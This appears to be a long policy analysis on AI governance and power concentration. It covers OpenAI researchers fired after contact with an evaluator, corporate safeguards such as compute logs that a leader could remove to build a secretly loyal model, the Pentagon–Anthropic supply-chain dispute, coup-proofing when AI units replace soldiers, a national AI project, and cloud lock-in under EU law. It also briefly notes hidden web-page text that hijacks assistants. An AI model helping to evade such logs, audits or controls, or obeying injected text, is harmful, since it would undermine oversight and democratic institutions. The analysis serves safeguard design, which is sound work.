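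The researchers reject this account. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

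The fired OpenAI safety researchers addressed their letter of 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

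The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company needs to stop employees from leaking secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But an outside evaluator learns much of what it knows from employees, who will be careful what they tell it if they could be fired for a misjudged message. The remaining staff could become just as cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because they cannot tell what they are allowed to share.

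A company could reduce this danger by writing down in advance what its employees may tell each evaluator. It could also require an independent committee's consent before dismissing anyone who deals with evaluators. The committee could examine the evidence in private, so the company would not have to publish its secrets to defend itself. If the committee agreed, the remaining staff would have more reason to believe the dismissal was fair.

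### Whether removable safeguards are worth having

Internal rules did not stop a leader against his will in any of these events. Altman returned within days of his dismissal in 2023, the 2026 pauses were voluntary, and the three researchers lost their jobs while the company had several safety bodies. The record gives little reason to think that internal checks alone could restrain a determined chief executive with a loyal staff.

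Safeguards that a company's leaders can remove can still deter some attempts to seize control, as Forethought argues, and removing them may alert other people. An executive who secretly wants a model loyal to himself can do a great deal if nobody keeps logs. If the company keeps them, he has to falsify them, persuade an engineer to exempt his computing jobs, or abolish the logging system, and each of these gives someone a reason to ask questions.

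The less burdensome a safeguard is, the more suspicious its removal looks. Suppose that 1% of leaders intend to seize control, and that 80% of those would first remove a particular safeguard. If 10% of honest leaders would also remove it because it slows research, its removal raises the probability of bad intent from 1% to only about 7%. If the safeguard is so light that only 1% of honest leaders would remove it, the probability rises to about 45%. These figures are invented, but for the same reason, removing a simple log can be a clearer warning than removing an elaborate approval process that everyone complains about.

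A patient leader could remove a company's safeguards gradually to avoid giving a clear signal. He could shorten a review one month, exempt a small team the next and leave a trustee's seat empty, with a plausible reason each time. An emergency or a competitor's breakthrough would give him an even better excuse. The company can make gradual removal easier to see by reporting every safeguard change to the same outside auditor, who keeps a running list, and by delaying each change for 30 days unless it makes the rules stricter.

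The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. After the October letter, reporters and the public learned of the dispute within hours, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day. If an auditor discovers that a chief executive has exempted his own jobs from the log, she can tell the board, but the board may support him. She can also tell the state, but SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to suspend a model's internal use.

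## Governments as buyers, overseers and possible captors

Unlike auditors and trustees, a government can order a company to stop using a model, send in inspectors, or buy from another supplier. But it also commands an army and a police force, and AI could let its leaders do without the soldiers and officials who might refuse their orders. A law that strengthens the government against AI companies therefore has to settle who checks the government. The United States had an early test of both problems in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over how the armed forces could use Claude.

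### How the dispute began

Both sides accept most of the history that Judge Rita Lin set out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use for these agencies were looser than the public ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves.

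In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

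On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

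Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump announced on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for those that relied on it. Hegseth then announced, also on social media, that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, citing two laws. A day later the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

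### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two legal grounds in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
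| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She saw no reason to suspect the company of planning sabotage. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties for criticism. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

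In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The majority held that such restrictions can count as manipulation under the 2018 law even if the supplier means no harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile actors who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, warns that the majority's reading could cause an openly stated licence condition to be treated as a security risk.

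The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and partly because they drew different conclusions about the government's motives. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, when Krumins and Ligon (2026) last updated their record of it, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's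 favour in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier's refusal is a safeguard

On one reading, Anthropic did what a conscientious officer might do. It refused to help with two uses that could be dangerous under a bad government, and it publicized a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed in private emails. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

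The refusal was a weak check on the government, however, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had already moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon by seven months at most. Preventing a use altogether would require a law against it or a refusal from every capable supplier.

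The other reading starts from the danger of depending on a company that can overrule its customer. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials could phone the company during an operation to ask for an exception, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a real prospect of "new red lines".

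The general worry is sound, because a company that could disable or secretly alter the models running an army could blackmail the government or help someone overthrow it. But there was little evidence that Anthropic had such power. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or change or shut down a model it had delivered. The two prohibitions existed only in a contract, not in the software. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation in question. The government eventually relied on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version, but Lin noted that many other suppliers could do the same.

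A government can keep the benefit of a supplier's refusal and avoid most of the danger by letting the supplier refuse in advance but not interfere later. The buyer can look elsewhere if it learns the supplier's limits before signing, but it depends on the supplier's decisions if those limits can change during a war. A contract could therefore let the supplier set limits at the start, but require it to deliver a copy it cannot control remotely and to give long notice before withdrawing. The government would test each new version before using it, as the Pentagon already did with Claude.

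Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and a court may never review a secret programme. A legislature that wants to prevent mass surveillance by AI should prohibit it by statute instead of relying on companies to refuse.

### What a legislature has to decide

**Which agencies may use frontier models.** A legislature could approve each use of AI separately. It might let a tax agency use AI to answer letters but not to choose whom to investigate. Forethought wants a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. In one of its scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let him proceed. If he needed the legislature's permission for each kind of use, he would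 have to persuade it before replacing the officials who object.

Legislators and judges also need AI that the executive cannot take away. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, agreed to supply Claude to all three branches. Within days of Trump's order, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that agencies share, and about a dozen other federal bodies began to drop Claude. A president under investigation could try to cut off his investigators in the same way. Congress and the courts could protect themselves by signing their own contracts.

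**How many suppliers to require.** Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company can change from month to month. Using several suppliers also helps guard against capture. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from multiple providers, which would keep one company's secret loyalty from spreading to every system.

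A government with two AI suppliers can keep operating if it loses one. With three, an official who gets conflicting answers can also see which system disagrees with the other two. But the suppliers must be independent, so they can't all run on one cloud or build on the same underlying model. Governments also have to prepare a replacement early, because vetting can take a long time. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret work took 18 months.

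Buying from several suppliers on identical terms limits their power over a government but does little to protect citizens from that government. In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". If every supplier accepts that clause, none will have contractual grounds for refusing to help with a lawful but dangerous programme. A legislature could forbid agencies to punish a supplier for limits on use that it disclosed before signing, while leaving the agencies free to buy elsewhere.

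**Who must approve military uses.** The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required three senior officials to approve many such weapons before development and again before use. All of them served under the same president, who could pressure them all to approve. A legislature could require its own consent for the few uses that matter most in a coup, such as deploying autonomous weapons at home or putting AI in charge of the units that guard the capital. Battlefield decisions would be too urgent to wait for a legislature's consent.

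Existing AI laws leave much military use of AI unregulated. The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In the United States, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust limits on military AI in the annual defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

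The 2010 law requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed no such measures, and Congress did not ask for more detail. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

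Lin could expose these failures because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its records. That took almost six months, although she had suspended the measures within a month. A stronger law would make a designation lapse automatically if the committees did not receive a complete explanation within, say, 30 days. Secret uses of AI are harder to check because the people affected may not know they have grounds to sue. To check those uses, a legislature needs inspectors with security clearances and enough technical skill to examine the systems. Forethought recommends building such expertise in both the legislature and the executive.

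### What prevents coups

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the book Davidson drew on, Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and studied ten in Ghana closely. He compared three explanations for why a side wins: it has more force, it has more support among soldiers, or everyone expects it to win. He favours the third, under which a coup is a coordination problem among soldiers.

His figures by rank fit that explanation. Coups led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about two-fifths, and those led from the lower ranks less than a third. Generals often command few troops directly, but they can convince everyone else that the coup's outcome is already decided. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 included the heads of the army and the KGB, but they failed to create that impression, and state television even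 showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank.

James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves by giving sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, building a second army alongside the regular one, and setting several security agencies to watch the soldiers and each other. The second army only had to stop the units that could reach the capital in time, not defeat the whole regular army. These regimes lasted for decades, and in Iraq and Syria they followed a long series of coups. Because all three regimes were long-lived, they can't be used to estimate how often the same methods fail.

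Erica De Bruin has tested one of these methods, counterbalancing, on a much larger scale, using data on presidential guards, militarised police and militias in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) and a later book, she finds that coups are less likely to succeed where such forces balance the regular army. But she does not find that counterbalancing deters attempts, and creating a new force raises the risk of one soon afterwards, because officers resent losing money and status to a rival. Counterbalancing can also turn a short coup into a civil war, since both sides have the means to keep fighting.

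A ruler's protectors may turn on him. In Syria in 1984, Rifaat al-Assad used the force that guarded the regime to challenge his brother, President Hafez al-Assad, who had been ill. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly to counterbalance the army. Their commander helped the army remove him in 2019, and the two forces went to war with each other in 2023.

### When software replaces some of the soldiers

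Replacing only some soldiers with AI could already make a coup much easier. If a coup requires ten unit commanders to obey, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is less than 3%. Replacing five of them with AI systems that always obey raises that chance to 17%, and replacing eight raises it to 49%. Real commanders influence one another, so the first figure could be much higher, but each replacement still removes someone who might have refused.

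AI units would also change the coordination problem Singh describes. Human soldiers hesitate and look for signs of what others will do, which gives a defiant broadcast time to sway them. An AI unit that follows its commander would act regardless of who appeared to be winning. Designers could require AI units to check for a digitally signed order from a court or the legislature before acting inside the country. The units could then identify the legitimate side without guessing, provided the plotters had not captured the signing keys.

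Forethought proposes that no one person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Quinlivan's work suggests how to decide how many systems are enough. A general who controls 5% of a country's drones might be harmless if the drones are on a distant border, but very dangerous if they are an hour from parliament. The limit should therefore apply to the forces that could reach the capital, the broadcasters and the main data centres before anyone else could respond. Officials should also count drones that one person could take over through a software update, even if someone else normally commands them.

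Counterbalancing can work with AI systems only if the rival systems have separate suppliers, software keys and commanders. The rulers in Quinlivan's study used it to protect themselves from their armies, but a democracy must protect its institutions from its rulers as well as its armies. Two robot forces that both obey the president would not stop him from ignoring an election. The US National Guard is a partial model because governors normally command their own states' troops, but the president can call those troops into federal service.

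De Bruin's warnings also apply to automated armies. The officers whom robots replaced would resent a rival force, even though the robots would not, and a plan to automate an army could provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Fighting could also escalate faster, because machines would not share human soldiers' reluctance to fire on their colleagues. Giving the second force the power to disable the first force's systems would be safer than giving it weapons to destroy them, but someone who captured that power could leave the country defenceless. An army could reduce the risks of a coup and of rapid escalation by automating repairs and transport first, and by keeping people in the units near the capital until it had tested the new controls.

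### A single national project

Some people want the US government to combine frontier AI development into one national project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Supporters want to pool talent and chips, end the race between domestic companies, and put the most powerful technology under elected leaders instead of company executives. The five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. A single project with all that compute could pause without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

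The argument about elected leaders is serious, since company boards have rarely restrained a determined chief executive. But merging the companies would leave no other domestic developer able to match the project, and few people outside it would know enough to audit it or recognise misconduct. The government would have no other supplier, and researchers dismissed from the project would have no other frontier employer in the country.

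The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have gone very differently if a single government project had been developing advanced AI. The Pentagon could switch models because other companies made them, and Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demand and sue because it had other customers, its own lawyers and a reputation to defend. If the head of a government laboratory refused the same demand, the president could replace him, and the public might never hear of it.

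The original Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can weaken oversight. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was leading an investigation into military spending when the war secretary persuaded him not to look into one of the project's plants. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in 1945. The secrecy had a good wartime reason, but because of it almost nobody in Congress could ask what the money was for.

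Forethought would avoid centralisation "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks", and would want safeguards against a coup built into any plan for it. Its recommendations for AI developers and governments, together with its proposal for a temporary coalition project, suggest the terms on which critics might accept one:

1. The government shows that regulating separate companies would not reduce the danger enough.
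2. The legislature passes limits on military and political use before the merger.
3. The legislature and the executive both oversee the project, each with its own technical experts.
4. Several independent groups test the models and audit them for secret loyalties.
5. Bodies outside the project can use its strongest models, so its leaders have no exclusive access.
6. The security around the weights holds against the project's own leaders.
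7. The project ends on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to extend it.

The fourth condition is especially hard to meet, because the best auditors of a frontier model are often people who build competing ones. A government could apply Davidson's idea of mutual audits by keeping two separate laboratories inside the project. In 1952, the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. But one president could merge the project's two laboratories or replace both directors.

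The fixed end date also needs a plan for what happens next. If the companies have handed over their chips, staff and weights, a legislature that wants to close the project may have nobody to take over the work. It could prepare by keeping the companies in existence and specifying in the original law which assets each would get back.

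## Distribution channels and the customer's ability to switch

Many businesses, hospitals and schools could not replace their AI supplier as quickly as the Pentagon planned to replace Claude. They use whichever models their cloud company or software supplier offers, then build so much around one of them that leaving would cost more than accepting higher prices or worse service. A rival with an excellent model and plenty of chips may therefore find few customers able to switch to it.

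### How a channel steers the choice of model

The owner of a channel rarely needs to ban a competing model. A hospital that keeps its records in Microsoft's cloud will usually pick a model from that cloud's catalogue, because its lawyers and security staff have already approved the supplier. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and adds that Amazon and Microsoft seem to keep much of the extra demand from AI inside their own ecosystems.

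The owner of an operating system can let its own assistant read the screen and act inside other apps, while a competing assistant has to work as an ordinary app. A messaging company can exclude other companies' chatbots. The operator of a model repository can decide which models appear first in a search and which load with a single line of code.

Search engines can put an AI product in front of people who never asked for one. In July 2025, Google said that AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, reached more than two billion people a month. But prominent placement does not guarantee success. Microsoft built its Copilot assistants into Windows and Office, and in October 2025 it reported 150 million monthly users across the Copilot family. ChatGPT, which most people had to seek out, had 800 million weekly users.

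Researchers have studied defaults most closely in web search. The court in the US case against Google's search monopoly found that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Edge users may like Microsoft's products more than other people do, so this figure probably overstates the effect of the default. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues avoided this problem by running a field experiment, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But a third of those who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it, and when the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back.

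If AI assistants are similar, a menu of competing assistants on a new phone would do little by itself. Rules that let people easily try a competitor, with their own data already loaded, would do more.

### How customers become dependent

A customer's dependence on an AI provider usually builds up from decisions that were sensible at the time. A company puts its documents where its AI system can search them and sets permissions for what each employee and agent can see. Copying the documents to another system is easy, but someone has to rebuild the permissions there. If the company has fine-tuned a closed model on its own examples, it can't take the fine-tuned model when it switches providers, though it can take the examples.

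Engineers also write instructions, tests and connecting software around how one model behaves. Open standards help with the connecting software. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives different models a common way to connect to databases and other tools, but it does not make a new model respond to old instructions in the same way.

Agents that work for a company for months create a newer kind of dependence. They store a history of past decisions, customers' preferences and workarounds for the company's odd procedures that may not be written down anywhere else. In March 2026 Anthropic and Google both began letting people import what another company's chatbot had stored about them. With Anthropic's tool, the user asks the old chatbot to list what it remembers and pastes the answer into Claude. This works well enough for one person's preferences, but a business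 could not check whether the list was complete, and the old supplier could make its model reveal less.

Contracts also discourage switching through exit penalties and discounts that depend on future spending. Staff skills may be the hardest thing to replace. If an insurer's AI system has handled claims for three years, the employees who used to handle them may have left, leaving the insurer unable to process claims by hand.

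The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, and a company can put new work on a second cloud without moving its existing work. Even so, a provider that loses so few customers has little reason to worry about losing more.

### What a supplier can charge before leaving pays

Suppose that an institution could buy equally good AI services from a competitor for $10 million a year, that moving would cost $3 million, and that it plans two years ahead. If its present supplier charges a fraction *p* more than the competitor, leaving saves $10 million × *p* a year, or $20 million × *p* in total. Leaving pays only if

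*p* > 3 / (10 × 2) = 0.15.

The supplier can therefore overcharge the institution by up to 15%, or $11.5 million a year, without giving it a financial reason to switch. The supplier could also let the service decline by an equivalent value, or impose conditions the institution would otherwise refuse.

The overcharge an institution would tolerate depends greatly on how far ahead it plans. It would tolerate 30% if it looks only one year ahead, but only 10% if it looks three years ahead. Fast progress in AI tends to shorten the planning horizon, because a manager who expects the ranking of models to change within weeks cannot be sure that a competitor's advantage will last long enough to recover the cost of switching. An exit penalty of $2 million would raise the tolerable overcharge in the two-year example from 15% to 25%. If the agents' stored history adds $500,000 a year to the cost of switching,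 the tolerable overcharge rises by another 2.5 percentage points every year.

The institution can lower the cost of switching suppliers by keeping its data, instructions and agents' histories in documented formats, along with its own set of tests for judging a new model. It can also keep a second supplier connected and tested. The table assumes that each day without the service costs $200,000.

| Preparation | Cost of moving | Largest tolerable overcharge | Time to replace the supplier | Loss if the service suddenly ends |
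|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 15% | 6 months | $36 million |
| Portable systems | $1 million | 5% | 2 months | $12 million |
| Portable systems and a tested second supplier | $0.4 million | 2% | 2 days | $0.4 million |

Suppose keeping the second supplier ready costs $400,000 a year. Compared with portability alone, it reduces the possible overcharge by three percentage points, or $300,000 a year, which is less than it costs. But it would also save $11.6 million if the main supplier suddenly stopped. Counting both benefits, the second supplier is worth having if the chance of a sudden stop is more than about 0.9% a year. An institution that justifies its backup only as a bargaining tool will probably cancel it in the next round of budget cuts.

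### A failover exercise

An institution can test its second supplier by cutting itself off from the first. It should start with a service that people would miss within a day but that staff can take over safely if the test goes wrong. A hospital might try appointment letters before anything that affects treatment.

| Step | Sign of a pass | Sign of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Set the longest acceptable interruption and the lowest acceptable accuracy | Managers sign both limits before the exercise | Managers choose the limits after seeing the results |
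| Export the data, instructions, agents' histories and permissions | The institution's own staff load them into the second system | Only the main supplier can produce or read the files |
| Block the main supplier, including its cloud and login service | Work resumes within the time limit | The backup turns out to need the same cloud, login or underlying model |
| Run the second system for two days at the busiest time of the month | The second supplier provides the capacity it promised | It limits usage or charges more than the budget allows |
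| Have staff compare both systems' work without knowing which is which | Accuracy stays above the limit, and agents keep to their permissions | Errors rise, or an agent can open files it could not open before |
| Return to the main supplier and merge the records | Every transaction appears once | Staff find lost or duplicated transactions |

The third step is the most likely to produce a surprise. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. A second AI supplier would not have helped a school whose teachers needed a Microsoft login to use it.

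An exercise in which one institution switches to a backup supplier cannot show what would happen if a large supplier failed and thousands of customers competed for the same spare chips. A financial regulator could test this by having several banks switch on the same day. EU banks and insurers are a good place to begin because the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them since January 2025 to have exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions, and to test those plans. Elsewhere, a purchasing officer can require a switching exercise in the contract and repeat it after each major change of model.

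### Europe's right to switch

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud companies of every size. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring their data out.

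The ban on fees will help some customers, but data transfer is often a small part of the cost of switching. If it accounts for $100,000 of the $3 million in the example, abolishing the fee lowers the overcharge a customer would tolerate before switching only from 15% to 14.5%. The act also allows early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts.

Its technical duties are strongest for basic computing and storage, where the old provider must help the customer get equivalent results from the new one. Providers of more specialised software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in machine-readable form. A company switching AI agents would therefore get its files, but no assurance that another agent could do the same work with them.

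### Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it is large enough and has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud companies had not qualified because their customers are mostly organisations, which makes individual users hard to count.

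The European Commission can also designate a company after an investigation. It opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025, reached preliminary findings against both on 25 June 2026, and confirmed them on 8 December. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the main reasons: the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU, they have led the market for nearly two decades, and proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave. Their investments in AI reinforce these advantages.

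Both companies have six months to comply. By then, almost 19 months will have passed since the investigations opened, and developers will have released and replaced several generations of frontier models. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业* (张 and 张, 2026).

Kirkwood identifies two articles that clearly apply to switching. One forbids gatekeepers from restricting users' ability to switch between software services they reach through the gatekeeper's platform. The other requires continuous, real-time data portability, which would make it much easier to keep a second supplier's copy up to date. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports that a Commission official also said the companies may not use data from services they host to compete with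 those services, or impose disproportionate penalties on customers who leave. The rule on exit penalties could matter more to the institution in the example than the Data Act's ban on transfer fees.

Some press reports prematurely list interoperability among the new duties. The DMA's main article on technical interoperability covers operating systems and virtual assistants, and the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has said only that cloud companies may face such requirements in future. The designation makes it easier for customers to leave Amazon or Microsoft, but it does not oblige either company to list a competitor's model in its catalogue, because the DMA's duty to give businesses fair access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks.

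The Commission itself has doubts about whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. A third investigation, opened in November 2025 to examine that question, is still under way, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The designation is too recent to have measurably affected switching or market shares. The rate at which customers switch providers would be a better early measure than market share, which can stay the same while suppliers cut prices to keep customers.

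### What the companies say against it

Amazon calls the decision wrong in fact and law and will appeal. It argues that the new duties will deter investment and raise costs for European customers. Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* reported that Amazon also complained in June that the duties overlap with the Data Act. The two laws do overlap on portability, but the DMA gives the Commission direct power over the two largest companies, while national authorities enforce most of the Data Act. Amazon has not shown how much the extra duties would cost, nor has the Commission estimated customers' savings.

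Microsoft's main complaint is that the Commission left out Google. Google Cloud has about 14% of the world market, compared with 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft, and a Commission spokesman said Google was left out because it was "playing a less important role for now", according to Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*. That reason is defensible for cloud computing in general but much weaker for AI, because Google owns more AI compute than anyone else and sells its own frontier model, Gemini, through the same cloud. If the rules hold back Amazon and Microsoft, European customers could end up depending on Google instead. The Commission could investigate Google later, but if that took as long as the present cases, customers might be locked in before it finished.

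The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that businesses do not rely on clouds to reach consumers, and argues that the Commission should use ordinary competition law against any proven harm. However, a travel company whose booking site runs on Amazon's servers does rely on a cloud to reach consumers. But consumers do not choose Amazon when they book a flight, so the cloud differs from an app store, and duties written with consumers in mind may fit it badly. Ordinary competition law would avoid that problem, but cases would take longer, and each would deal with one company's past conduct.

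### Rival assistants on phones and in messages

An assistant that can read messages, open apps and make payments needs access to features controlled by the phone's operating system. The DMA requires companies with designated operating systems to give other companies' products free access to the features that their own products use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this on Android, where its Gemini competes with other assistants. The Commission also began deciding whether AI chatbot providers are entitled to the search data that Google must share with competing search engines.

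Google responded that further rules could harm privacy, security and innovation. Apple had made a similar argument in June 2024, when it withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU. The dispute delayed most of these features for European iPhone users until spring 2025, about five months after Americans got them.

The security concern deserves more weight for an assistant than for most apps. A web page can contain hidden text that an assistant mistakes for its user's instructions, and a badly protected assistant might then send private messages to a stranger. But Gemini and Siri face the same danger. The DMA lets a gatekeeper take security measures that are necessary and proportionate, and a regulator could enforce that limit by requiring every assistant, including the gatekeeper's own, to pass the same published security test. Users could also grant access to messages, payments and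 the screen separately.

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026, while keeping its own Meta AI in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained a system designed for businesses talking to their customers. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and in February the European Commission proposed similar emergency measures. In March Meta offered to admit competing chatbots in Europe for a fee. A high enough fee can have the same effect as a ban, particularly since Meta pays nothing to offer Meta AI to the same people.

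OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp. Most of them could install the ChatGPT app, so the ban did limited harm to OpenAI. A start-up without a well-known app would have lost much more.

### The Google search remedies

American courts have approached AI distribution through an antitrust case about search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. When he decided on remedies in September 2025, he was also concerned that Google might use the same methods for AI.

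His judgment therefore covers Gemini as well as search. Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for either, or require phone makers to distribute Gemini to get the Play Store. It can still pay for default placement, but those contracts must end after a year, so competitors can bid again. Google also has to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The judgment runs for six years. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

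Even if exclusive contracts are banned, everyone can still freely choose the same supplier. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that a new version of Siri would be based on Gemini models. Apple chose Google's technology itself and kept its existing link to ChatGPT. But one developer's models will underlie the built-in assistants on both of the world's main phone systems, so someone who switched from Android to an iPhone to avoid Gemini might still be using it.

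### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main public library of open-weight models and datasets, and maintains widely used software for running and training models. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). That implies annual revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia may expect rapid growth, but the price also suggests that it values Hugging Face's position between model developers and their users.

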